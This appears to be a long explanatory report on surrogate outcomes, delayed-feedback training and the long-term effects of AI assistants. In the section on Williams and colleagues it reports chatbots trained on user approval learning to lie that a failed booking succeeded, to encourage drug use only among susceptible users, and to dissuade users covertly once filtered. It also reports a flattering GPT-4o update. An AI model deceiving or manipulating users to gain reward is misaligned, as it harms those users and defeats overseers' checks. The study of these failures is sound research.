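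Participants also warned that the uncertainty range for an index learned from observational data can be too narrow, because it accounts for chance but not for a causal path the index misses or a hidden common cause. Two organisations reported that their observational indices had nevertheless agreed well with later launch decisions. But companies have so few long experiments that their checks often couldn't detect whether the assumptions had failed.

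Participants preferred to learn an index from past experiments, by looking at how early effects related to later ones. This method needs at least as many long experiments as the index has measures, and it can mislead. Suppose one group happens to get slightly more enthusiastic users. Its early and late results will both be higher, even if the treatment does nothing. Across many experiments, these chance differences make the measured early and late effects rise and fall together, and a statistician may conclude that one predicts the other. Shuffling the group labels at random, which removes any real effect, produces the same pattern.

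One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two halves and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other, because the random errors in the two halves are independent. This problem can also affect the method of plotting each medical trial as a single point, especially when the trials are small.

### Nine years in California

In a much longer test, on job training, an index did far better than the early value. In the late 1980s California randomly assigned welfare recipients to GAIN, a programme that helped them find work. Athey and colleagues had nine years of quarterly records from four places. They set aside the later records from one of them, Riverside, and tested whether they could predict those records.

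The index was built from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, regardless of whether they had been in the programme. It used their employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters to predict their average employment over all 36 quarters. The index was then applied to 4,405 participants and 1,040 controls in Riverside. The programme's real effect there was to raise the share of people with work in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points.

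| Quarters of Riverside data used | Effect on employment so far, in points | Forecast for nine years, in points | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

With six quarters the forecast was almost exactly right, while the effect so far was nearly twice the true nine-year figure, because the programme's benefit faded. The forecast for earnings was close too, at $239 a quarter against a real gain of $249. Athey and colleagues say that the six-quarter index also cut the standard error for employment by 35% compared with waiting for the real outcome. (The rounded figures in their tables imply a somewhat larger cut.)

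This is the best result for a surrogate index in any of these tests, because the forecast got the size of the effect right as well as its direction. But the first row matters as much as the third. After one quarter, the usual 95% range for the forecast ran from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below the actual 6.4. The range after three quarters also missed the actual figure. A researcher in the programme's first year would have had a precise but badly wrong forecast, and could have discovered the error only by watching the forecast rise as more data came in. Athey and colleagues know that six quarters were enough because they had data for all 36 quarters.

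The full records also made it possible to test the assumptions. Surrogacy appeared to hold with six quarters of data, since participants and controls with the same early records had almost the same employment over the nine years. Comparability did not hold. Employment was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early records, which is more than chance would explain. The forecast was probably still accurate because this difference lowered the figures for both participants and controls.

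Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data would have been compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The estimate's precision came mostly from that assumption, which was nearly true in this case.

The forecasters had some advantages that the study assistant's builders would lack. After six quarters, they already knew a sixth of the nine-year average, and they were studying adults, whose recent employment is a good predictor of their future employment. A maths test at 13 is a much weaker predictor of salary at 40.

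### Nine more trials, and forecasts that were too low

One success could be luck. Economists have repeated the exercise with nine randomised trials in development economics. They chose trials that had run for a long time and had enough participants. They built the index in several ways and compared its forecasts with the effect on the real long-run outcome in each trial.

The forecasts tended to understate positive effects, by 0.05 standard deviations on average, however the researchers built them. The researchers suspect that the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes helped and that the prediction formulas were biased. But the forecasts' standard errors were only 52% as large as those from the real outcomes.

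If earnings at 40 have a standard deviation of $60,000, an error of 0.05 standard deviations is $3,000 a year, five times the 1% effect that the builders hope to detect. This is only a rough guide to scale, because those trials involved different programmes and outcomes.

Whether the index's extra precision outweighs its bias depends on the size of the experiment. If the index is always 0.05 standard deviations too low and has half the standard error of the real outcome, its average squared error is smaller only when each group has fewer than about 600 people. In a small trial, chance adds more error than the bias does. With 157,000 children per group, the real earnings would give a standard error of about $210, and a bias of $3,000 would be about 14 times as large, though the index would still be available 27 years sooner.

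The researchers suggest treating the forecast as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This seems risky for a new kind of exposure. The forecasts for most of these programmes were too low, presumably because the programmes also helped people in ways that nobody measured. If a new exposure caused an unmeasured loss of persistence, the forecast would be too high.

The evidence from the nine trials was inconclusive on whether a longer gap makes the bias worse. A formula that predicted the outcome better in the older data was not noticeably less biased. There were some signs that forecasts were more accurate for simpler programmes.

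### Forecasts of births and deaths

Demographers have checked forecasts over longer periods, though not forecasts of treatment effects. They often want to know how many children a generation of women will have in total, before those women have finished having children. This is the partial-cohort problem again, with births in place of new businesses. Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä (2018), in *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility*, tested 20 methods on women whose families were already complete. They hid each generation's records after some age between 20 and 39, forecast its average number of children by age 40, and compared the forecast with the actual average. This gave 8,652 forecast errors across 1,096 birth cohorts in 29 countries.

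The simplest method assumes that birth rates at each age will stay at their latest observed level. Only four of the other 19 methods consistently beat it. The method that ranked first overall is barely more complicated. *Projecting the Contribution of Assisted Reproductive Technology to Completed Cohort Fertility* explains that it continues the trend of the past five years for five more years and then holds the rates constant.

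For each of the five best methods, half the errors were 1.6% or smaller and nine in ten were 8.7% or smaller. For the method that came last, the same two figures were 7.2% and 42.8%. These results mix easy forecasts with hard ones, since a forecast for a woman of 39 covers only one more year. For forecasts that started before age 25, the winning method was mostly no better than holding the rates constant.

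Bohk-Ewald and colleagues found that six of the methods' eight uncertainty ranges were much too narrow. The platform experts complained of a similar problem with their indices, and California's first forecasts had the same fault. Forecasters in very different fields seem to underestimate how large their errors can be.

Forecasts of life expectancy look slightly further ahead. *Probabilistic mortality forecasting with varying age-specific survival improvements* used data from 1965 to 1990 to predict life expectancy from 1991 to 2011. It judged two of the methods it tried, including its own, satisfactory for British women.

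Predicting a total for a whole country is easier than predicting a treatment effect, because errors about individuals average out over millions of people and the trends are often smooth. An error of 1.6% would be excellent for a national birth forecast, but it is larger than the 1% effect the builders are looking for. The error would cancel out of the comparison only if it affected children with and without the assistant equally.

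### From nine years to 28

In these tests, the longest stated period for comparing a forecast treatment effect with the real one is nine years, in California, though some of the development trials may have lasted about as long. The population forecasts cover 20 or 21 years. The study assistant's builders would need a forecast over 28 years, more than three times as long as California's, starting from children who have never had a job, and they cannot learn from any test described here how large an error to expect.

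A longer test, over about 31 years, is now possible because the first pupils in Project STAR turned 40 around 2020. A researcher with access to their tax records could use their school results at nine to forecast how small classes would affect earnings at 40, then check the forecast against what they earned. But STAR can reliably detect only effects of about 5% or more, so a forecast could be wrong by a few percent and still appear to pass.

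## What happens when a system is trained on a short-term stand-in?

A manager at Netflix can use a forecast once, to decide whether to launch a finished change. In training, the forecast becomes the reward, and thousands of small updates push the system towards whatever raises the forecast, so a flaw in it can do far more damage. Even so, engineers have found several ways to start training before the real outcome arrives, which differ mainly in how much they depend on a proxy.

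### Purchases that haven't happened yet

Someone who clicks on an advertisement today may not buy anything until next month. Engineers training a system to choose advertisements could wait a month for the full result, but the data would then be stale. Counting everyone who hasn't bought yet as a failure avoids the wait but often mislabels the newest clicks. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes a compromise from earlier work in which engineers record each click as a failure at once, then add a second record, marked as a success, if a purchase follows.

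Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, adds a model of the delay itself. One model predicts p, the chance that a person will ever buy, and another predicts how long buyers take. If the share of buyers who still haven't bought after t days falls exponentially, the probability of seeing no purchase by then is

(1 − p) + p × e^(−λt)

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy later. A larger λ means buyers act sooner. Chapelle fits the models by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed records as probable as possible (*Display advertising*, 2017). Unfinished records therefore count, but less than finished ones.

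Suppose one in five people who click eventually buys, and the delays follow an exponential curve with an average of ten days. Someone who hasn't bought after ten days still has an 8% chance of buying. After thirty days, the chance is about 1%, and the system can safely count the click as a failure in training. Later researchers kept the idea but dropped the exponential curve, because real delays often follow daily patterns.

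This method needs no proxy, since the system still learns from purchases, but it does need some outcomes to arrive early. If the study assistant's builders wanted its users to start businesses, a few users would do so by 20, and training could begin with them. If the builders cared about earnings at 40 instead, they would have no outcomes to train on until users turned 40 in 2054.

### Eight days of podcast listening

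An outcome that arrives late may become easier to predict as time passes. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) studies how Spotify can find new podcasts that listeners keep returning to. The reward is the number of days on which a person plays a show during the 59 days after discovering it. Waiting for that number would mean recommending new shows for two months without feedback on whether listeners return to them.

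Their system starts with a belief about each new show, which comes from 200 older shows with complete records. Those records contain the usual amount of listening on each day and show how far a good start tends to last. New listening then changes the belief. With a single early measurement, the calculation would be

new forecast = old forecast + K × (early listening − expected early listening)

K = c / (v + s/n)

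Here c is the covariance between shows' early and final results, a measure of how strongly they go together. The variance of the early results is v between shows and s between listeners to the same show, and n is the number of listeners. The full method does this calculation for all 59 days at once. Suppose c is 0.5, v is 0.25 and s is 2.5. Then K is 1 with ten listeners and nearly 2 with a thousand. If the first week beats expectations by 0.4 days, the forecast rises by about 0.8 days with a thousand listeners but only 0.4 with ten, because a good start among ten people may be luck.

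The system chooses what to recommend by Thompson sampling. For each show, it draws one plausible value at random from its probability distribution for that show's value, then recommends the show with the highest draw. A show whose value is still uncertain sometimes gets a high draw, so some listeners get to try it. A show that is clearly doing badly almost never gets one, so the system stops recommending it long before its two months are up.

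McDonald and colleagues tested the method on listening records from 200 other shows. A version that waited for complete results had almost no information to guide its choices for 60 days. A version that used a proxy, whether a listener came back the day after discovering a show, kept pace for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on a small set of second-rate shows. The system that updated its estimates every day performed almost as well as a hypothetical one that received all 59 days of data immediately. With enough listeners, eight days of data explained half the variation between shows' final averages, and a month explained 95%.

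*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper on the same system, reports that Spotify now uses the idea in its main recommender, after randomised tests showed large benefits. The paper also proves a limit on regret. Early results can shrink this limit by up to a factor of e^(−I), where I is the amount of information they carry about the final result. If they carry none, the limit is the usual one for delayed feedback.

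When tested without what it had learned from older shows, the system did about as badly as the version that waited. Its speed therefore depends on having finished examples of the same kind, which AI tutors don't yet have. Another reason to expect less from the method elsewhere is that Spotify's system only chooses among shows other people have made. It can't rewrite a show so that listeners come back on the second day, whereas training can change everything a language model writes.

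### Discounts for subscribers who would otherwise leave

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used a surrogate index to decide whom to treat. In August 2018 they ran an experiment at *The Boston Globe* that cut the price of a digital subscription from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Each discount cost the newspaper about $15.50 if the subscriber would have stayed anyway. A system rewarded for two months' revenue would tend to offer too few discounts, because most of the benefit comes from people who remain subscribers for years.

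Instead of waiting years, Yang and colleagues recorded six months of payments and reading, and used older subscribers' records to predict long-run revenue from them. They then searched for the discount rule that would bring in the most predicted revenue, given what the newspaper knew about each subscriber beforehand. The best subscribers to offer a discount are those whose revenue it would raise most, who aren't necessarily those most likely to leave. An experiment at a telecommunications company had shown that contacting customers who might leave could make more of them go, perhaps because it prompted them to reconsider their plan.

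A forecast can get the size of an effect wrong and still lead to the right decision. Yang and colleagues prove that the assumptions behind a surrogate index are enough for choosing the best rule, and that somewhat weaker assumptions can also work.

In July 2019, Sigerson and colleagues used the rule in a second experiment with six offers, including a gift card and a thank-you email. They assigned some offers at random so they could keep updating the rule. They estimate that the two experiments raised subscription revenue by $4–5 million over three years. In the first experiment, the rule based on forecasts did about as well as one based on actual long-run revenue, and better than rules based on short-term proxies. They caution that the comparison with actual revenue had low statistical power. It ruled out a large loss from using forecasts but could have missed a moderate one.

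### Fast feedback for the skill, slow feedback for the setting

*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) uses fast and slow feedback for different decisions. Engineers first use plentiful fast feedback, such as clicks, to build a family of policies. They either adjust a trained policy (for instance, by moving suspected clickbait down the page) or train several with different weights on clicks, likes and purchases. The system then needs the slow feedback only to learn which policy suits which user.

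This can greatly reduce the slow data needed. In a numerical example, a policy has 50 adjustable values, and fast feedback sets 49 of them well. Learning only the last one from slow feedback takes about 98% less slow data than learning all 50 from it. For the study assistant, ratings and quizzes could teach the model to explain fractions well in two styles, one that starts with a hint and one that starts with the answer. Earnings data would then be needed only to choose between the styles, perhaps separately for confident and hesitant pupils.

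Rastogi and colleagues tested the method in three settings, all with simulated long-term rewards. One setting used real data about people on a video platform, but the researchers wrote the formula for whether those people returned. In that test, the policy that maximised clicks brought few people back, while the two-level system kept the return rate high but got fewer clicks. In a chatbot test, the "long term" was five turns of conversation, which another language model scored at the end. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that public data with real outcomes on several timescales are hard to find.

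The slow feedback also only helps developers choose among the systems that fast training has produced. If training on quick ratings has made all of them too eager to help, choosing among them later won't produce a patient tutor.

### Letting the rater see what happened next

A rater who judges a chatbot's reply immediately has to guess whether the advice will turn out well, and the reply influences that guess. For example, if a chatbot wrongly tells a shopper that a television has an 8K screen, she may rate the reply highly because she expects to enjoy the television.

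In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to remove this incentive with *hindsight simulation*. After the chatbot gives its advice, a simulated shopper decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, for instance that the television lacks the screen she asked for. The rater sees this outcome before comparing the chatbot's performance with an alternative, so the chatbot can no longer gain by raising false hopes.

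Another language model provided the ratings used in training. As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated shoppers became more satisfied, but the actual value of their purchases fell below zero. When the ratings were made with hindsight, both satisfaction and actual value rose.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned them to one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 straight after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return the product. The value score is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

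| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally right after making their decisions, so a company that compared those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

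The simulated future is very short, however. It covers one purchase and ends when the shopper finds out whether she got what she asked for. Liang and colleagues also simulated restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, again checking whether the choice met a stated requirement. They accept that outcomes with many stages will need a more elaborate simulation.

They also argue that the simulator needn't be perfect, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user. That protects against false promises, but if the simulator consistently overrates one brand of television, a chatbot can still get a higher reward by steering people towards that brand. A simulator for the study assistant would have to predict how a hint given to a student at 12 affects their pay at 40, which the builders don't know.

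### Why a good predictor can make a bad target

Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave an example of how a proxy fails. A company looks at its past experiments and finds that changes which raised activity on day 7 also tended to raise it on day 60. A team then raises day 7 activity by sending every user a notification every seven days. People open the app on day 7, so the proxy goes up, but the product has given them no reason to return on day 60.

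The company's original finding was correct, but the notifications raise activity in a new way, as a leaked exam paper raises scores without teaching any maths. The participants thought an index built from notification experiments could be very misleading about ranking, and might become outdated even for notifications as the experiments change.

A person designing one tutoring programme might never think of a trick like this. Training tries so many variations that it is likely to find one if it exists, and it then reinforces whatever raised the reward. Researchers were unlucky to find heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths. Training a system to reduce the number of irregular beats would lead it to such drugs whenever they suppressed the beats best.

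Proxies can also fail even when nothing games them, because someone picks the best of many versions. Suppose the builders forecast the effects of 100 versions of the study assistant on earnings. The true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of $100 a year, and the forecasts' errors have a standard deviation of $300. The version with the best forecast will typically have a predicted gain of about $790 a year, but its true effect will average about $80, because it ranked first mostly through a lucky forecast error.

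Comparing more versions widens the gap between the winner's forecast and its true effect. With 10,000 versions, the highest forecast is about $1,220, but that version's true effect is about $120. The builders still gain a little in this example because the errors are unrelated to the true effects and very large errors are rare. If a few versions had enormous errors and none had an enormous true effect, a wide search would mostly select versions for their errors, and the winner might be no better than an average version.

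Testing the winner again on new children would help if its error came from chance, since the second group is unlikely to be lucky in the same way. But if the index ignored a loss of persistence, the second test would repeat that mistake, and the builders would see the predicted $790 again.

### Two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small language model that had already had safety training and trained it to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from users simulated by other language models.

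In one setting, users talked about their problems as they might to a therapist. Some of them wanted to use drugs or steal and approved when the chatbot encouraged them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training. In another setting, the booking system failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the user couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

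Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users willing to do so. The model learned to recognise those users from what it knew about their characters, and encouraged them to take drugs while giving everyone else sensible advice.

No one had to program this behaviour, because a model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by giving harmful advice to the 2% who approve of it and sensible advice to the other 98%. An average over all users would hardly reveal the harm, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Training also produced harmful behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

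The study's weakness is that its users were invented. The researchers decided how susceptible users would respond, and their descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the result also held without those hints. The experiments show that a chatbot trained this way will learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but they don't measure how many real people would respond this way. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve.

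### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Real users' ratings contributed to a milder failure in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people. According to the company, the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked useful separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company believed the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, its usual tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its launch process and released the update. It later said that it had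 focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

This explanation fits the experiments with simulated users, but it is the company's own reconstruction, and because several changes were made at once, we can't tell from it how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The episode was also easy to catch, since anyone could see the flattery in a single reply and users complained within days. It would be harder to catch an assistant that slowly made children less willing to work alone, because no single reply would look wrong.

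### Christiano's argument about trial and error

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, made a general argument about such failures. A campaigner who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work, and use more of those. But if the campaigner wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, trial and error won't work, because no quick result shows whether the help has succeeded. The campaigner has to understand what they are doing and why it should help.

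Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals they can measure quickly and goals they can't. Companies' ability to persuade customers would improve faster than their ability to inform them. He fears that human reasoning about what we want would gradually lose influence to systems shaped by trial and error around simple measures.

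People can notice bad proxies and replace them. YouTube found within three months that demoting tabloid-style videos eventually raised watch time, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Companies have a reason to keep looking for bad proxies because they want customers next year as well as today. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But he argues that as systems become more complicated, people will need trial and error to make the repairs too, and will judge them by something else that is easy to measure.

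That reply is speculative, since it depends on how well people will understand future systems. A simpler reply, which seems stronger for outcomes that take decades, is that people can replace a bad proxy only after they have seen it fail. If the harm appears only in earnings at 40, training could push in the wrong direction for 28 years before anyone sees it. The argument is weaker where early signs of the harm exist and someone is measuring them, for example with an afternoon's test of whether pupils can work without the assistant.

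### What the remedies have achieved

In one attempt to repair their models, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the model's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. But its scores on the tests for flattery and toxic language improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the repair had worked.

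They also had a stronger language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The chatbot was now trained only on conversations that passed the filter, and a discouraging remark about the weather was much harder to recognise as harmful than a lie.

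Hindsight simulation has the best results with real people, cutting the share of buyers who regretted their purchase from 64% to 23%. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. When Liang and colleagues used hindsight simulation to train a model only on shopping conversations, its average score on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while ordinary training on immediate ratings lowered the score to 0.43. But these tests, like the shopping study, check facts that someone can look up straight away.

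For slower harms, the workshop participants saw no substitute for long experiments. Even a few can show whether an existing index still works, and the participants thought they were often worth running. But an index may be least reliable for the most damaging changes, because teams tend to stop experiments that start badly.

The study assistant's builders could keep a random group of pupils on an older version and compare them with pupils on the newer one as they grow up. They could test at 13 how well the pupils work alone, then look at their exam results at 16 and their first wages in the 2030s. If pupils on the newer version scored higher on the training reward but did worse on these measures, the builders could stop training on that reward long before 2054.

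## What is known about the lasting effects of AI assistants, and should they be trained on them?

If some pupils stayed on an older version for years, the builders would have much longer records than researchers usually get for AI assistants. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues review studies that follow chatbot users over time in *Long-term Measurements* (2026), and say that randomised trials typically last weeks. The longest study they name ran for 12 weeks and looked at how intimate people felt with a chatbot and how much they told it about themselves.

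### Twenty-eight days with a chatbot

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type or to use one of two voice versions, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

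On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Among people who chatted for the same length of time, those with a voice version finished a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But voice also made people chat for longer, about 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day depending on the version, compared with 4.4 for text. Matching people on time spent therefore weakens the comparison by undoing part of the random assignment. At six minutes a day, for example, it compares ordinary voice users with text users who are keener than most.

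Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied only how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They found a direction in a language model's internal calculations that corresponds to this trait, then shifted the calculations along it by different amounts to make five chatbots, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, confided in users and claimed to have feelings. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the five for five to ten minutes every weekday. The table compares the two warmer chatbots with the two colder ones.

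| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation (0 to 100) | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2, indistinguishable from zero |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |

People grew less keen on the warm chatbots and gradually came to like the cold ones more. They also became sadder each week when conversations ended, more so with the warm chatbots, although most of that rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overstate how much people will like this behaviour later. The warm chatbots' lead shrank by about 0.36 points per conversation, judging from their figures. At that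 rate, the lead would disappear after another eleven conversations, but it might instead have levelled off at 3 points. The trial stopped too early to show which.

A study of single conversations would have missed some of these effects. In a separate trial, 1,506 people talked to one of the chatbots once, and a month later its warmth had made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companions.

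The researchers also randomly assigned the topic. People who spent the month on emotional subjects liked their first conversations more than people who discussed politics, but finished with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. It isn't clear that the emotional conversations did any harm. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed emotions were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were better off. (Nobody randomised who joined which trial, so this last comparison is weaker.)

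### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of sycophancy, the fault that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen because easy agreement could do harm.

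By the end of the study, users of the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. They spent just as much time with other people, but rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot.

The evidence for harm is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory measure. Of the study's four main outcomes, flattery clearly changed only one, the preference for the chatbot's advice over people's. It had no clear effect on how well people felt others understood them, their willingness to admit they might be wrong, or how highly they rated themselves.

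In a shorter experiment in the same paper, another 500 people tried all three chatbots for three turns each without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Training a chatbot on choices like these would make it more flattering. Ibrahim and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the effects grow or level off over months or years.

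### A year in a cancer clinic

The longest of these studies is about the skills of people using a tool quite unlike a chatbot. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff at a North American hospital group that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. The software proposes a dose for each part of the body, and the staff check and adjust it. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops, and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

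By the hospital's own figures, planning was 15% faster with the software and the plans were slightly better. But a planner who used to draft three or four alternatives by hand now often stopped at one or two, and a senior doctor said his intuition was "rusting". By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower without the software. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan from scratch, they took longer than they used to.

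This is the kind of harm that quick measures miss, but the study can't show how large or common it is. It had no comparison group, and most of the evidence for lost skill is self-reported. The exercise without the software was informal and involved very few people. The researchers also added a feature partway through to discourage staff from accepting plans too readily, so they weren't observing the software alone.

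Some staff found their own remedies. One made at least one plan a week by hand, and another got colleagues to bet a coffee on what the software would propose. Ehsan and colleagues suspect the risk is greatest for newer staff, who never fully learned to plan by hand. A 12-year-old who learns fractions with an assistant is in a similar position because she has no earlier skill to fall back on.

### One day out of a year

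The study assistant's builders would have to wait 28 years, about 365 times as long as the four-week trials lasted. Participants also used the assistants little. In the ChatGPT trial, the average person chatted for about two and a half hours in total, which a child with homework every evening could exceed in a week.

Staff at the cancer clinic began to voice concerns after a few months, and reported clear losses of skill only from about the sixth month. A four-week study there would probably have found faster planning and happier users, but missed the loss of skill.

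None of these studies followed schoolchildren. Denton and colleagues cite research on American and Hong Kong adolescents which found that those who confided only in chatbots could feel less meaning and purpose, but a troubled teenager may have nobody else to confide in. They also report that tutoring software from before generative AI improved learning results, and that newer assistants may help when they are designed to support learning but can otherwise make it worse. They add that many pupils are still developing the judgment to know when to ask for help, and that constant help might weaken it.

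Even a perfectly measured effect at four weeks would not solve the surrogate problem, because the builders still wouldn't know whether or how a drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction affects a person's life at 40.

### What the 2026 proposals would train on

Several researchers think developers should act before the decades have passed. Their proposals differ mainly in what they would measure.

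Mitchell and colleagues want to estimate how users change by having a program read their messages over months and track signs of distress, dependence or fading skill. Timing matters as much as content. Someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring the subject, while someone who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be getting worse.

They would use these measurements in training by including preferences collected over longer periods and lowering the reward when users show signs of lost skill. A live system could also adjust its instructions when a user's writing changes suddenly. This is a research plan, and they report no model trained this way.

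They warn that a program's estimate of someone's state of mind can be a poor substitute for a proper questionnaire, and that people who don't mention a problem may still have it. Training would make the second weakness worse. A system that lost reward whenever users showed doubt about their abilities might learn to avoid subjects that raise such doubts.

Denton and colleagues are less specific about the training signal. They want training to balance immediate usefulness against effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of control over their lives, measured over days, months and years. But they don't propose a formula, and they say evidence about lasting effects isn't yet used systematically in training. They also warn that a longer horizon doesn't help users much if the company is still measuring the wrong thing. When companies with recommender systems moved from clicks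 to "long-term value", they mostly defined it as whether people kept using the product.

Anderson and colleagues would leave ordinary assistants as they are and add an optional mode for life advice. In that mode, users could ask the assistant to carry out a task, think a problem through with them, or challenge them. Suppose a user keeps asking whether someone who rarely replies is still interested in her. She may rate "They're probably just busy" highly every time, but weeks of such answers could stop her from facing the truth. The mode would instead favour conversations that leave people with less regret or greater clarity.

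The provider would find out which conversations do that by asking willing users days or weeks later. Anderson and colleagues would first use the answers only to evaluate the assistant, and would train on them once researchers had shown that they measured something real. This is also a proposal that has not been used to train a system. The closest method anyone has tried may be hindsight simulation, which uses imagined consequences in training.

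None of the three proposals depends on outcomes that take decades. Developers could already make more modest use of slow data. The warm and cold chatbots differ in one adjustable setting, which a developer could choose based on a month of results.

### The assistant that recommends banking

The case for training on later outcomes is that quick ratings reward flattery, excessive help and other behaviour that may harm people slowly. The evidence supports this over a few weeks, and evidence from the clinic suggests it also holds over a year. But rewarding systems for how people's lives turn out would cause a different problem.

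Suppose better teaching of fractions raises earnings at age 40 by 1%, or $600 a year, and that bankers earn $40,000 a year more than teachers. An assistant that persuaded one child in fifty to become a banker instead of a teacher would raise average earnings by $800 a year. Training on earnings would therefore favour persuading children to change careers over teaching them maths better, even though nobody had asked for that. Changing what people do with their lives may be the most reliable way to raise their scores on a life-outcome measure.

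Anderson and colleagues respond to the worry about paternalism by proposing that users choose the mode, that the assistant give its reasons when it disagrees, and that users be able to overrule it. Training would also put separate limits on manipulation. This is a fair answer for an adult arguing with an assistant about one decision, but it works less well for a child who hears a slightly more enthusiastic remark about finance every week. Mitchell and colleagues point out that persuasion spread over many conversations is harder to detect than persuasion within one, and the child can't overrule influence she hasn't noticed.

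Defenders argue more convincingly that assistants already influence people. A month with a warm chatbot made users more interested in AI companions and slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, and developers who train on quick ratings never see such changes. Assistants would therefore still influence users if developers refused to train on long-run outcomes. But training on those outcomes would reward influence that is now a side effect. Training on earnings, for example, would keep selecting for whatever affected people's careers most, and assistants would get better at affecting them.

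The builders could avoid some of these problems by asking the person at 40 whether she is glad of how her life has gone. But an assistant could also earn a good verdict by lowering her hopes. If she wanted to be a doctor at 12 and the assistant gently talked her into something easier, she may still be content at 40. Data wouldn't settle whether to count the wishes she had at 12 or the ones she ended up with, so the builders would have to decide.

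### Who decides what went well?

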